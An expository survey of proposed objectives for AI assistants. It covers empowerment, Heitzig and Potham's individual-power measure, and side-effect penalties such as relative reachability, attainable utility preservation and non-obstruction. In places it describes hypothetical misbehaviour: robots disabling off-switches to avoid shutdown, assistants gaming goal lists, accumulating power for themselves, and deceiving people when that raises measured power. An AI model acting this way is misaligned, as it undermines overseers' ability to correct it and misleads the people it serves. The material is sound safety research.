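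The proof also changes what E means. It assumes a horizon so long that what the person does now no longer affects where they end up. Today's actions then carry information about the distant future only because they reveal the person's goal, which shapes where they spend their time. For example, a resident's trip to the kitchen this morning has no effect on which room they will be in ten years from now, but it suggests that they like to cook and so are often in kitchens. In the limit where the theorem applies, effective empowerment measures how much people's actions reveal about their goals rather than how much control those actions give them.

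An assistant under the absolute objective would still give weight to permanent harm. A dead person has no empowerment afterward, so the objective counts a death as a large loss. Salge and Polani rely on the same property when they offer human empowerment as a substitute for Asimov's first law. But the theorem's assumptions exclude such losses, so it can't show that the objective weighs them correctly against gains elsewhere.

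## Maximizing people's power to reach goals

The assistants described so far try to increase a person's influence over future states, whatever those states are. In *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, Heitzig and Potham (2025) proposed that an assistant should instead increase people's ability to reach goals. They recast the theory in August 2026, and it is now the most developed version of the absolute objective. It draws on the economist Amartya Sen, who judged people's welfare by what they are able to do and be.

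A person can have a lot of influence over their surroundings and still be unable to reach any of their goals. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues, including Heitzig, give an example with four possible goals and three steps in which to act. One assistant blocks the way to all four goals but lets the person flip any of seven switches unrelated to the goals. At each step the person can flip one switch or none, so there are 8 × 8 × 8 = 512 possible histories and 9 bits of empowerment. A second assistant freezes the switches and clears the way to every goal. The person can then set off for any of the four goals at any of the three steps, or stay put, which makes 13 histories and 3.70 bits. An assistant that maximizes empowerment would act like the first one, leaving the person unable to reach any of the four goals.

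Heitzig and Potham also want a measure that allows for human error. A resident whose lock always opens the wrong one of two rooms still has a full bit of empowerment, but if they never realize the lock is reversed and keep asking for the room they want, they will never get into it. Under Heitzig and Potham's measure, this resident's power depends on whether the assistant expects the resident to work out that the lock is reversed.

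### What the assistant has to know

The assistant needs a world model that covers the possible states, what everyone can do in each, and how likely each result is. It also needs a list of goals a person might have and a model of how a person would act if they had a given goal. A goal is any set of states, such as all those in which the resident is in the kitchen. The assistant doesn't form beliefs about which goals people actually have.

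Heitzig and Potham suggest a model of human behaviour in which a person sometimes acts out of habit, which includes following social norms. Otherwise the person tends to choose actions that lead to the goal but makes mistakes, and a parameter β controls how many. The person's beliefs about what other people will do may also be wrong. Heitzig and Potham expect that designers could derive the list of goals from language models, which already represent what people in general want, without collecting data on particular individuals.

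This requires less than goal inference does, but perhaps not much less. An assistant that can predict what a resident would do if they wanted the kitchen could use the same prediction to infer from the resident's behaviour that they want the kitchen. Heitzig and Potham deliberately leave out that step because they share the usual doubts about goal inference. They also describe a middle course, in which the assistant starts out ignorant of a person's goals and gradually gives more weight to those the person's behaviour suggests.

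### The chance of reaching one goal

The basic quantity is *capability*, written C(s, g) for a person in state s and a possible goal g:

- C(s, g) = 1 if the goal already holds in s
- C(s, g) = 0 if everything has ended without the goal being reached
- C(s, g) = γ × the expected value of C(s′, g) otherwise, where s′ is the next state

The number γ, between 0 and 1, expresses the person's patience. Capability is the probability of reaching the goal, reduced for delay. If γ is 0.99, a resident one step from the kitchen has a capability of 0.99 for reaching it, and a resident ten steps away has 0.90. If a faulty lock sends the resident to the wrong room 10% of the time and they cannot try again, the capability from one step away is 0.89.

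Heitzig and Potham derive this from six requirements. Capability must depend only on how likely each course of events is. It must be zero exactly when the goal is out of reach, and one only when the goal is already met. Until the goal is met, capability may depend only on the possible capabilities one step later and their probabilities, and it must rise continuously as these improve. If two situations share a possible outcome, that outcome must not affect which of them is better.

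These six requirements determine only the general form of the formula, which transforms each possible later value, averages the results, and transforms that average. Heitzig and Potham describe using the plain discounted probability as a pragmatic choice of the simplest formula that fits, so a designer could accept all six requirements and still use a different one.

### Adding up the goals

A person's *individual power* combines the capabilities for all possible goals:

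I(s) = log₂ Σ C(s, g)^ζ

The sum runs over every goal on the list, and the exponent ζ (zeta) is greater than 1. The requirements determine much more of the formula here.

| Requirement | What it adds to the formula |
|---|---|
| Only the capabilities matter, not which goals they belong to; power rises with each; goals with equal capability in two situations don't affect which is better; unreachable goals add nothing | Power depends on a sum, over all goals, of some function of capability |
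| Moving capability from a less attainable goal to a more attainable one raises power | The function curves upwards |
| Reducing all capabilities by the same factor never changes which of two situations is better | The function is C^ζ, with ζ above 1 |
| Power over two unrelated parts of life adds up | The logarithm |

If we ignore delay and don't count being in the hallway as a goal, a resident who can reach any of four rooms with certainty has log₂ 4 = 2 bits of power, the same as the resident's empowerment. The exponent ζ matters when outcomes are random. Suppose the resident can choose between two doors, each of which leads at random to one of two rooms. All four rooms then have a capability of 0.5. With ζ = 2, the sum is 4 × 0.25 = 1, so power is log₂ 1 = 0, whereas a resident with a reliable choice between two rooms has 1 bit of power. Empowerment is 1 bit in both cases.

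The second requirement in the table is debatable. Suppose a person has a 90% chance of reaching one goal and a 30% chance of reaching another. With ζ = 2, their contributions add up to 0.81 + 0.09 = 0.90. If the assistant makes the first goal certain but cuts the chance of reaching the second to 20%, the total rises to 1.04. A person who wants the second goal has lost a third of their chance of reaching it, even though their measured power has risen.

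The requirements don't determine the value of ζ either. Heitzig and Potham favour 2, partly for symmetry. With four rooms and ζ at 2, full control gives 2 bits and a lottery that puts the resident in a random room gives −2 bits, so the two extremes are equally far from zero. But this symmetry holds only if being in the hallway satisfies no goal. The general theory requires every state to satisfy at least one goal, which means the sum is never below 1 and power is never negative.

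The result also depends on how the designer lists the goals. If "in the kitchen with the radio on" and "in the kitchen with the radio off" replace the single goal of being in the kitchen, the kitchen counts twice. Heitzig and Potham acknowledge that such choices can distort the measure and allow manipulation. They consider making every state a possible goal instead, but then each setting of the seven switches would also be a goal, and the assistant would again have reason to prefer the switches. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues add that an assistant maximizing this kind of power can game the choice of goals.

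### How power relates to empowerment

Heitzig and Potham prove a link between the two measures for a single choice made once. If every outcome is a possible goal, the person is perfectly rational and ζ is 1, then individual power is at least as large as empowerment. For larger values of ζ, power is at least as large as the maximum of

I(A; S) − (ζ − 1) × H(S | A)

which is the mutual information minus a penalty for unpredictable outcomes. The two-room house with a lock that fails one time in ten shows how loose this limit can be. With ζ = 2, the formula gives 0.53 − 0.47 = 0.06 bits, while the resident's power is log₂(2 × 0.81) = 0.70 bits.

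This result doesn't justify using empowerment as an objective, because it fails in both of the cases that led Heitzig and Potham to replace empowerment. It requires every outcome to be a goal, which excludes the useless switches, and it doesn't hold for a person who makes mistakes. Heitzig and Potham conjecture that similar inequalities hold for sequences of choices but haven't proved it.

Ruiz-Serra and colleagues prove a link in the other direction that does cover sequences. If no course of events can satisfy two goals at once, a given level of individual power guarantees a minimum level of empowerment. For the two-room house, this minimum is 0.53 bits, which equals the resident's empowerment. So people need influence to reach their goals reliably, but they may have influence and still be unable to reach any goal.

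They also tested how often the measures agree in ordinary conditions, using 1,000 random environments. Each environment had 50 states, with eight actions and five outcomes per state, and a perfectly rational person for whom every outcome was a possible goal. The rank correlation between empowerment and individual power averaged 0.58, so the two measures ranked about four in five pairs of states the same way. These conditions favoured agreement, because the environments contained no useless switches or wrongly wired locks.

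### Choosing better actions more often

The assistant combines the power of everyone concerned, now and later, into one long-term score in bits, giving extra weight to the people with the least. It does not always take the action with the best score. Heitzig and Potham propose soft maximization, in which the probability of an action a is proportional to

2^(β_r × Q(a))

where Q(a) is the score that the assistant expects after taking the action, and β_r sets how strongly it favours better scores. An action that scores one bit higher is twice as likely if β_r is 1, and 32 times as likely if β_r is 5. At β_r = 0 the assistant acts at random, and as β_r grows it approaches full maximization.

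Heitzig and Potham use soft rather than full maximization because their measure will almost certainly miss some aspects of power, and the world model will contain errors. An assistant that always took the top-scoring action would favour actions whose scores were inflated by these flaws. Soft maximization reduces this problem by making the assistant sometimes take a lower-scoring action, but that action may be one it correctly rates as worse.

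That loss depends on how many worse actions there are. With β_r = 5 and a single alternative that scores one bit lower, the assistant takes the better action 97% of the time. With a hundred such alternatives, it does so only 24% of the time. The rule also leaves some chance of taking any available action, however bad. In the 2025 paper, Heitzig and Potham consider an assistant that opens boxes of switches, some of which would destroy the world, and note that a soft maximizer would press one of these with some probability above zero. If the share of such switches grew from box to box, the assistant would at some point do better to stop opening boxes, though it might still open one by mistake. They suggest that the assistant should plan as if its later choices will be more erratic than they really will be, which would make it more cautious about approaching such switches.

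### How many options to offer

An assistant that maximizes empowerment should offer as many distinct options as it can. But Heitzig and Potham show that their assistant would stop adding options at some point, because people make more mistakes when choosing from longer menus.

Suppose the assistant offers k options, each of which fulfils a different goal. In their model of human error, a person picks the option they want with probability

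C = e^β / (e^β + k − 1)

so a larger β means fewer mistakes. All k goals have this same capability, and individual power is therefore

I = log₂ k + ζ × log₂ C

The first term grows with the length of the menu and the second shrinks. Setting the derivative with respect to k to zero gives 1/k = ζ / (e^β + k − 1), and hence

k = (e^β − 1) / (ζ − 1)

For β = 3 and ζ = 2 this comes to about 19 options.

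| Options offered | Chance of picking the wanted one | Individual power, in bits | Empowerment, in bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 95% | 0.86 | 1.00 |
| 10 | 69% | 2.25 | 3.32 |
| 19 | 53% | 2.40 | 4.25 |
| 100 | 17% | 1.51 | 6.64 |

When ζ is 2, the best menu under this measure is so long that the person picks the wrong option nearly half the time. This is true for any β, however careful the person is. Most people would probably prefer ten options and a 69% chance of getting what they want. A designer can shorten the menu by raising ζ, and at ζ = 10 the same person would get two options. But Heitzig and Potham's arguments for ζ = 2 don't concern menus.

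The best menu length is also very sensitive to β. The 2025 paper suggests that people err between 0.1% and 5% of the time, which corresponds to a β between about 3 and 7. Over that range, the best menu grows from 19 options to about a thousand.

### When to ask for confirmation

Heitzig and Potham also examine when an assistant should check an order before carrying it out. A person wants either A or B and says the wrong one with probability ε each time. The assistant commits in advance to act only after hearing the same order k times in a row, which means asking for confirmation k − 1 times. If the answers conflict, they start again. Each answer takes one step, and delay lowers the person's capability.

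With ε = 10% and γ = 0.99, the two versions of the theory give different answers.

| Times the person must give the order | Capability, 2026 version | Capability, 2025 version |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.891 | 0.900 |
| 2 | 0.964 | 0.984 |
| 3 | 0.958 | 0.988 |
| 4 | 0.941 | 0.980 |

In the 2025 version, the best choice is three orders, so the assistant asks back twice. In the 2026 version, it is two orders and the assistant asks back once, because the formula now includes the delay from the final, successful round as well as from failed ones. With that delay included, a second confirmation isn't worth the wait. Even one confirmation reduces the chance of ending up with the wrong result from 10% to about 1.2%.

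The assistant asks more often when the person is more patient. At γ = 0.9999, the best choice is four orders. A higher error rate can also lead to more questions, but only up to a point, because a very error-prone person often fails to confirm a correct order. An assistant that maximized empowerment would have no reason to ask, since empowerment doesn't account for mistakes.

These numbers apply to an assistant that considers only the person's present power. An assistant that also considered later power would have another reason to wait, because waiting keeps an irreversible choice open. Heitzig and Potham therefore expect such an assistant to ask more often. They argue that it would still obey eventually, since a person whose orders never took effect could not reach the goal.

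### Why the assistant makes commitments

The confirmation model assumes that the assistant can bind itself to a rule. Heitzig and Potham argue that the assistant would want to do so, because people can plan better when they know how it will react.

The 2025 paper illustrates this with two tasks, A and B, and two buttons. The assistant can promise that one button will produce A and the other B. It can also keep its plan for the buttons secret, or simply carry out one of the tasks without waiting. With ζ = 2, these choices give a perfectly rational person the following power:

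- 1 bit with a promise, because the person can get either task for certain
- 0 bits if the assistant just does one task, because only one result is possible
- −1 bit with secret plans, because the person has to guess and gets the wanted task half the time

The assistant therefore makes the promise without knowing which task the person wants. But if the person presses the right button only with probability p, the promise is worth log₂(2p²) bits, which is negative when p is below about 71%. An assistant that expected the person to be less reliable than that would do one of the tasks without asking.

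In the 2025 version, the assistant models people as expecting it to take the worst action it has not ruled out. Heitzig and Potham say they chose this assumption to encourage commitments, not because it is realistic. In the two-button example, the result is the same if people expect an average action instead.

The 2026 version replaces this device with a more general theorem. It assumes that the assistant can commit at the outset to any complete plan and that it fully maximizes its objective. It also assumes that the assistant serves one perfectly rational person, who thinks it might do anything it hasn't ruled out and whose goals don't depend on whether it commits. Heitzig and Potham prove that the assistant can then do no better than to commit to the plan it would have followed anyway, and that in most cases this is strictly better than making no commitment. The assistant behaves the same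 either way, but the commitment lets the person act on accurate expectations.

A real assistant could not explain every detail of its plans. Heitzig and Potham suggest that if it had only a few buttons to label, it would look for a small set of behaviours that together serve as many goals as possible.

### What remains conjecture

All of these results concern toy models with one person, a few choices and a world model assumed to be correct. Heitzig and Potham also show that, in such a model, the assistant would usually let people pause it but not destroy it. Their 2026 paper lists other behaviours that they expect "without formal analysis", such as following social norms that help people reach their goals and being reluctant to provide the means of self-harm. In a small model from 2025, the assistant would give someone a pill that causes a permanent coma only if the chance of their taking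 it at any given step were below about one in a million.

Heitzig and Potham also expect some less welcome behaviours. The assistant might gain more power for itself than it gives to people, and it might deceive them. In an example from the 2025 paper, two people each decide whether to cooperate. If they predict each other correctly, one is certain to reach their goal and the other has a one-in-three chance. If each wrongly expects the other to defect, both cooperate and each has a three-in-four chance. Because the long-term score gives extra weight to the worse-off person, the assistant would prefer both to hold the false belief. Heitzig and Potham suggest penalising differences between what people believe about one another and what the assistant expects them to do, but say it isn't clear whether such deception is undesirable when it increases human power.

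The objective also gives the assistant little reason to keep people able to manage without it. Heitzig and Potham propose that the assistant's world model include a small probability that the assistant will stop working or turn against people, so that it avoids making them too dependent.

The 2025 paper contains one learning experiment. In a small grid world, a locked door separates a simulated person from part of the grid, and every open cell is a possible goal. In all five training runs, an assistant with ζ = 2 and β_r = 5 learned to fetch the key, unlock the door and step out of the way. This shows that a program can learn from the objective in a very small world. The experiment did not compare individual power with empowerment, and an assistant that maximized empowerment would also have had reason to open the door, so the result doesn't show that individual power works better.

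Heitzig and Potham have announced a companion paper on estimating the measure in larger worlds and testing the approach, but they do not appear to have published it as of early December 2026. The November 2026 paper by Ruiz-Serra and colleagues is mainly theoretical, and its simulations cover only single choices by a simulated person. In 2025, Heitzig and Potham cautiously concluded that their objective might be safer than giving an AI system a conventional utility function to maximize. Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig now do not claim that individual power, or any other measure they study, is a safe objective by itself.

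## The case for holding human options at a reference level

An assistant with a relative objective has a smaller job than the assistants described so far. It carries out the tasks people give it and tries not to reduce what they can already do. If people want more options, they can ask for them or create them themselves.

A relative objective is appealing largely because an assistant with no task gains nothing from errors in how human options are measured. Any measure will count some things wrongly, like the seven useless switches that outweighed a person's four goals. An absolute objective rewards an assistant for pursuing every miscounted option, and a more capable assistant will find more of them. With a relative objective, an assistant with no task gets its best score by leaving people as they are.

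The score also has a ceiling. With a reference level of 2 bits, a house of 1,024 rooms scores no better than the original four rooms under a one-sided penalty, and 8 bits worse under a two-sided one. So the penalty never gives an assistant a reason to gather resources for a larger house, though its task might. For example, an assistant that earns a point for every loaf it bakes has a reason to take over the kitchen permanently, and the penalty has to be large enough to outweigh those points.

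People's present options also reflect choices they have made. The resident chose this house and arranged it, so its four rooms probably suit them better than four rooms picked by a formula. *Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) points out that every reference level assumes either that the world suits people at the start or that the processes already under way do. The assumption is false if the assistant finds the resident locked in one room.

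Turner and colleagues add an argument about correcting mistakes. They treat designing an objective as a repeated process in which designers write a reward, watch what the robot does and rewrite the reward. The designers can correct a factory robot that goes to the wrong place, but the correction comes too late if the robot has already wrecked expensive equipment or injured a worker. A robot that stays able to pursue many objectives will probably stay able to pursue the right one, even before anyone has written it down.

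### Three choices

Designers of a relative objective have to choose what to measure, what baseline to compare it with and how to count departures from that baseline. *Low-impact agency* (Naiff and Goel, 2023), a review of the field, adds that the assistant must be able to predict the effects of its actions, since it can avoid only the changes it foresees.

An AI's impact should be measured by changes in people's options rather than by physical change. Naiff and Goel describe an AI that discovers its actions have slightly unbalanced the Earth, which will shift the orbits of the planets within a billion years. Measured by displaced mass, killing everyone alive would be trivial in comparison. Naiff and Goel also describe a proposal to list billions of features that people might care about, such as the air pressure in Dhaka or the closing price of the Shanghai stock exchange, and to have the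 AI keep them near their expected values. Measures of options don't need such a list, because they register a change only if it affects what somebody can do.

The choice of comparison can change the penalty a great deal. Suppose the assistant closes one of the resident's four rooms on Monday, and on Tuesday a storm floods another. The resident now has two rooms, or 1 bit. The three usual references give different penalties on Tuesday:

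| Reference | What the resident would have | Reference level, in bits | One-sided penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting state | The four rooms they had when the assistant began | 2 | 1 |
| Inaction | Three rooms, because the storm would have come anyway | 1.58 | 0.58 |
| Stepwise inaction | Two rooms, because doing nothing on Tuesday reopens neither | 1 | 0 |

Under stepwise inaction, the assistant received its penalty on Monday for the closed room. Each of these references can create its own bad incentives, such as a reason to resist changes people want.

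Designers must also decide how to count departures. Besides a two-sided or a one-sided penalty, they can use a floor, which is a level below which human options may not fall. With a reference level of 2 bits and λ at 1, the house gives these results:

| What the assistant does | E, in bits | Two-sided penalty | One-sided penalty | Floor at 2 bits | Floor at 1 bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opens all sixteen rooms | 4 | 2 | 0 | Allowed | Allowed |
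| Locks one of the four | 1.58 | 0.42 | 0.42 | Forbidden | Allowed |
| Locks two of the four | 1 | 1 | 1 | Forbidden | Allowed |
| Locks three of the four | 0 | 2 | 2 | Forbidden | Forbidden |

The two-sided penalty is exactly the same for opening twelve more rooms as for confining the resident to one. Few people would regard these as equally bad, so anyone who favours a two-sided penalty needs a good reason.

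A penalty also differs from a floor in that the assistant can accept it in exchange for a larger gain on its task. Suppose locking two rooms saves enough heating to earn the assistant 1.5 points. With λ at 1, it locks them because it loses only 1 point. With λ at 2, it would lose 2 points, so it leaves them open. A floor at 2 bits rules out locking them however much heating it saves, while a floor at 1 bit allows it without any penalty.

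### Relative reachability

Research on these objectives began with clumsy robots, not with human freedom. A robot that has to carry a box across a room may break a vase on the way because nobody told it that the vase mattered. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, proposed giving the robot its task reward minus a penalty:

r − β × d(s; s′)

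Here s is the current state, s′ is the reference state, d measures how far s departs from s′, and β sets how much the departure matters. They preferred a penalty to a ban because some tasks need irreversible steps. A robot that may never do anything it can't undo can't break eggs to make an omelette. With a suitable β, the robot will break the eggs because the reward for the omelette is large, but will walk around the vase because the detour reduces its reward only slightly.

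The obvious choice for d, the difficulty of getting back to the reference state, stops discouraging further damage after a robot's first irreversible action, because the penalty is then already at its maximum. For example, a robot that has broken one of a hundred vases has no reason to spare the others.

Krakovna and colleagues therefore compared how well the robot can reach every state, not just the reference state. The reachability of state y from state x is

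R(x; y) = expected value of γᴺ

where N is the number of steps the robot needs if it takes the best route, and γ is at most 1. If γ is 1, this is simply the probability of getting there at all. *Relative reachability* is the average loss across all n states:

d(s; s′) = (1/n) × Σ max(0, R(s′; y) − R(s; y))

The penalty is one-sided, since a state that has become easier to reach adds nothing to the sum.

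This measure does respond to the size of the damage, but each further loss adds less to the penalty. Suppose a room has a hundred vases, each intact or broken, and γ is 1. Breaking one vase puts half of all possible arrangements out of reach forever, so d is 0.5. Breaking a second brings d to 0.75, and after ten it is about 0.999. The first vase adds 0.5 to d and the tenth only about 0.001, so a robot that has already broken ten has almost no reason to spare the rest. The problem comes from treating all arrangements as equally important. Krakovna and colleagues suggest that designers could weight them differently, perhaps using human feedback, but the weights would then contain some of the information about human wishes that the method was meant to do without.

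Researchers tested the measures in small grid worlds. In one, a box blocks the robot's way to a goal. The shortest route pushes the box into a corner, where it stays permanently. A slightly longer route pushes it to the side, where the robot can still move it. Neither route lets the robot restore the exact starting arrangement. A robot with the simpler penalty took the shortest route, because both routes incurred the maximum penalty. A robot penalized using relative reachability took the longer route, whichever reference the researchers used.

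However, the researchers chose the weight β separately for each penalty and each world, by trying eight values and keeping the one that performed best. They judged performance by a score that reflected what the designers really wanted and was hidden from the robot. A designer who had such a score for the real world would not need the penalty, so the experiments show only that some weight produces the right behaviour in each of these worlds.

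Relative reachability also compares options one at a time before adding up the losses. Krakovna and colleagues note that a penalty on total empowerment would miss some side effects, because the total can stay the same when one reachable state replaces another. Suppose the assistant locks the kitchen and opens a broom cupboard. The resident still has four rooms and 2 bits, so a penalty on |E − E_ref| is zero. Comparing the five rooms separately, and ignoring delay, gives a one-sided penalty of 1/5 for the lost kitchen and a two-sided penalty of 2/5. The assistant could even lock all four rooms without changing the total if it installed two lamps, whose four combinations of on and off also come to 2 bits. So holding empowerment at a reference level doesn't by itself protect any particular option that people have.

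### Attainable utility preservation

Turner and colleagues generalized the idea from states to rewards. Besides the robot's main reward R, they give it a set of auxiliary rewards and penalize it for changing how well it could pursue them:

penalty(s, a) = Σ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, nothing)|

Qᵢ(s, a) is the most that the robot could collect of auxiliary reward i, counting later reward for less, if it took action a now. The second term is the same quantity if it did nothing at this step, so the reference is stepwise inaction. The robot then maximizes

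R(s, a) − λ × penalty(s, a) / Σ Qᵢ(s, nothing)

Dividing by the total makes the penalty a share of what the robot could otherwise have achieved. Researchers call the method *attainable utility preservation*. It measures much the same thing as relative reachability if each state has its own auxiliary reward for reaching it.

Turner and colleagues made this penalty two-sided so that it covers gains as well as losses in what a robot could achieve. Suppose a robot predicts that people will shut it down if it does nothing. A robot that is off can achieve nothing, so hiding in the factory or disabling the switch greatly increases what it could achieve on almost any reward. A one-sided penalty would ignore this gain, but a two-sided penalty counts it as an enormous change.

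One test of the argument used a world where the robot shuts down after two steps unless it disables an off-switch, and can reach its goal only by disabling the switch. A second world had a crate that the robot should not push into a corner, and a third had a person it should not bump into.

| Robot | Spares the crate | Avoids the person | Leaves the off-switch alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | No | No | No |
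| Relative reachability, losses only | Yes | Yes | No |
| Attainable utility, losses only | Yes | Yes | No |
| Attainable utility, gains and losses | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Same, without a model for looking ahead | Yes | Yes | No |

The full method also passed two tests that mainly concerned the choice of reference, and no other version passed all five.

The last row of the table shows that an assistant's caution under this objective is limited by the quality of its forecasts. A robot that does nothing at the first step can still disable the switch at the second. The ability to stay switched on is worth 250 units if the robot disables the switch now and 249 if it waits one step, so comparing single steps gives a difference of only 1. A robot that looks ahead nine steps, assuming it will do nothing in the meantime, compares being on with being off and finds a difference of nearly 250.

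Turner and colleagues generated the auxiliary rewards at random, so the rewards contained no information about crates, people or switches. They normally used thirty, but five were enough in the task with the crate. They take this as a sign that an agent able to achieve one thing is also able to achieve many others, which would explain why preserving a few arbitrary abilities protects the one that matters. This is not very surprising in a grid with one crate, since a crate stuck in a corner affects nearly everything the robot could do there. A larger world contains many things that might have no effect on a handful of random rewards.

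The method also offers a practical way to set λ. When λ is above 1, the robot does not finish its task, because finishing ends the episode and removes all its other abilities. Designers can start with a high λ and lower it until the robot does something useful. This works only if, as λ falls, the robot becomes useful before it becomes dangerous.

These tests are old and used tiny environments, but researchers still use this form of penalty. Overman and Bayati (2026) adapt it to language-model agents in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*. Their method replaces the auxiliary rewards with scores from several overseers and adjusts λ as the agent works.

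### The future-tasks method

The earlier methods worked in grid worlds but had little theory to explain why reachability matters. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, start from the idea that side effects matter because people may later want the robot to do something else in the same place. For example, a robot that breaks a vase can't later put flowers in it.

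The robot therefore gets an extra reward for being able to carry out an unknown future task. In the simplest version this is proportional to

Σ F(i) × γᴺ⁽ⁱ⁾

where F(i) is the probability that task i comes next and N(i) is the number of steps the robot would need to complete it. Krakovna and colleagues treat every state as an equally likely goal. This is an absolute objective applied to the robot's own options, and it gives the robot a reason to interfere with the world.

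They illustrate the problem with a world of two states, in which the robot starts in state 0. If it does nothing, the world moves to state 1 and can't return. If it intervenes, the world stays in state 0, from which state 1 is still one step away. Staying keeps both goals open at the price of a one-step delay for goal 1, so the robot intervenes whenever

F(0) > (1 − γ) × F(1)

When γ is 0.99, the agent refrains from intervening only if it assigns goal 1 at least 100 times the probability of goal 0. Any ordinary process that uses something up, such as eating a meal, has this structure.

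To remove the incentive, Krakovna and colleagues add a reference. Let N′(i) be the number of steps the robot would need for task i if it had done nothing since the start. The reward for the task becomes γ raised to the larger of N(i) and N′(i). Suppose γ is 0.99. If a goal would have been 20 steps away under inaction, bringing it within 10 steps leaves the reward at 0.82. If it would have been 5 steps away, letting it become 10 steps away lowers the reward from 0.95 to 0.90. When each action has only one possible outcome, this reward creates the same incentives as relative reachability with an inaction reference. Krakovna and colleagues prove that a robot without a task can then do no better than to do nothing, but the proof doesn't cover worlds in which chance plays a part.

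The experiments compared the two versions in five grid worlds. In the sushi world, a conveyor belt carries a dish to a hungry person, and the robot can take it off the belt. One world contains a vase, another contains a box, and the last two are puzzles with two or three boxes that the robot may leave stuck against a wall. The figures are the average number of dishes taken or side effects caused per episode when the robot uses a learned estimate of the future-task reward.

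| Extra reward | Sushi | Vase | Box | Two boxes | Three boxes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Ability to return to the start | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Future tasks, no reference | 0.64 | 0.12 | 0.22 | 0.53 | 1.04 |
| Future tasks, with a reference | 0.05 | 0.12 | 0.22 | 0.53 | 1.04 |

With an exact calculation instead of the estimate, the robot without a reference always took the dish and the robot with one never did. Both avoided every other side effect, though the exact method ran out of memory on the three-box puzzle.

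This is about as close as the early experiments come to directly comparing absolute and relative objectives, and the relative one does better. The reference changes nothing in the other four worlds, presumably because nothing there moves unless the robot moves it. It matters when other people are also acting. In the sushi world it helps because the person wants to eat. If the dish had been spoiled, the robot that took it away would have been the one that helped.

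### From the assistant's options to people's

All three methods measure what the assistant could reach or achieve. Naiff and Goel call such measures indexical, because they depend on who does the measuring. Often this makes little difference, since a broken vase is useless to everyone. But suppose the assistant has a master key and locks the resident out of the kitchen. The assistant can still reach all four rooms, so relative reachability gives a penalty of zero, even though the resident has lost 0.42 bits. If the assistant then hands over its only key, the resident gains a room and the assistant is penalized for losing one.

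Measuring the assistant's abilities also leaves a loophole, because the assistant could build a second machine that gathers power on its behalf while its own abilities stay the same. Naiff and Goel report that this can defeat a penalty on gains in ability but not a penalty on losses. The penalty on gains is the half of the two-sided penalty that kept the robot away from its off-switch.

A measure of human options avoids both problems, at least in principle, because it doesn't matter which machine locked the door. It also weakens the case for a two-sided penalty. Turner and colleagues wanted to count gains because disabling the off-switch increases what the assistant can do. But disabling it also takes away an option that people had. If the resident can reach four rooms and can either leave the assistant on or turn it off, there are eight possible results, or 3 bits. Disabling the switch leaves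 four results, or 2 bits. A one-sided penalty on lost human options therefore applies, provided that the designers included the switch in the measure.

The mathematics carries over easily. Heitzig and Potham describe their capability C, the discounted probability that a person reaches a goal, as a hybrid of reachability and attainable utility. Putting it in place of R gives a human version of relative reachability:

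d = average over possible goals g of max(0, C_ref(g) − C(s, g))

Estimating people's options is harder for the assistant than computing what it can reach itself, because it must predict how people would pursue each goal, both with its help and in the reference situation.

A stricter condition, *non-obstruction*, allows no loss on any goal at all. It requires that switching the assistant on does not make a person worse at achieving any goal in some chosen set G:

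V_on(g) ≥ V_off(g) for every goal g in G

V_on(g) is how well the person would do, on average, if they pursued goal g as best they could with the assistant running. V_off(g) is the same average if the assistant were never switched on. V_off(g) is the reference level, and it sets a separate floor for each goal.

The person's plan may change with the goal, but the assistant follows the same rule whatever the goal is. An assistant that cooks the resident an excellent dinner every evening and lets nobody else into the kitchen raises V for eating well but lowers it for learning to cook, so it obstructs. An assistant that cooks when asked and otherwise stays out of the kitchen can satisfy the condition for both goals. Non-obstruction also allows any amount of improvement but doesn't reward it. An assistant that opens twelve new rooms and closes none may easily satisfy the condition, but it gets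 no extra credit for the new rooms.

Non-obstruction helps explain why people want an assistant they can correct. If the assistant gets in the way of any of their goals, they can stop it or change it. But non-obstruction and correctability are distinct. An assistant that broadly increased what people can do and never let anyone alter it would satisfy non-obstruction. One that accepted every correction could still violate non-obstruction by doing damage before anyone had time to react. In *Human Control*, Carey and Everitt (2023) formally analyse non-obstruction alongside their own condition, shutdown instructability. They show that shutdown instructability implies appropriate shutdown behaviour, preserves human autonomy and avoids harm to the user.

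Non-obstruction forbids an assistant from leaving the resident less able to achieve any goal in G than they would be without it, which is very demanding if G is large. Suppose a skylight in the loft would greatly help the resident with a hundred goals, and its only drawback is that the loft would be slightly too bright for developing photographs. If developing photographs there is in G, the assistant may not install the skylight, even if the resident has no interest in photography. If G is small, someone has to decide which goals to leave out. Some must be left out in any case, since every assistant obstructs the goal of never having one, and an assistant that locks the front door at night obstructs the goal of burgling the house. The condition is also very hard to compute, because it covers everything a person might try with and without the assistant. It is more useful for comparing designs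 than as an instruction to program into an assistant.

### Floors

A floor on total human power is less restrictive than non-obstruction, because it allows losses on some goals if gains on others make up for them. Heitzig and Potham mention such a floor but do not develop the idea. An assistant could pursue some other aim, rather than maximize their long-term score for human power, under the constraint that the score must not fall over time, or must not fall below its starting value. They warn that either constraint might be impossible to satisfy.

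If the assistant can't stop a storm from flooding one of the resident's rooms, it can't keep the resident at the 2-bit floor, and the constraint doesn't specify which of the forbidden outcomes to choose. A designer could tell the assistant to come as close to the floor as possible, but it would then be maximizing the resident's empowerment again, at least until the resident is back above the floor.

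The two constraints also lead to different behaviour after an improvement. Suppose for simplicity that the score depends only on how many rooms are open, and the assistant opens twelve new ones. If the score must not fall below its starting value, the assistant may later close some of the new rooms. If the score must never fall, each improvement becomes permanent, and an assistant that foresees this has a reason not to open the rooms.

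A floor doesn't have to be a level that people once had. The philosopher Martha Nussbaum, who developed Sen's ideas about capabilities, argues that a just society must bring every citizen up to a threshold in each of ten central capabilities, which include bodily health, practical reason and control over one's environment. The threshold doesn't depend on how much people have now or had in the past. A floor of 2 bits therefore requires the assistant to provide four rooms even if it finds the resident locked in one.

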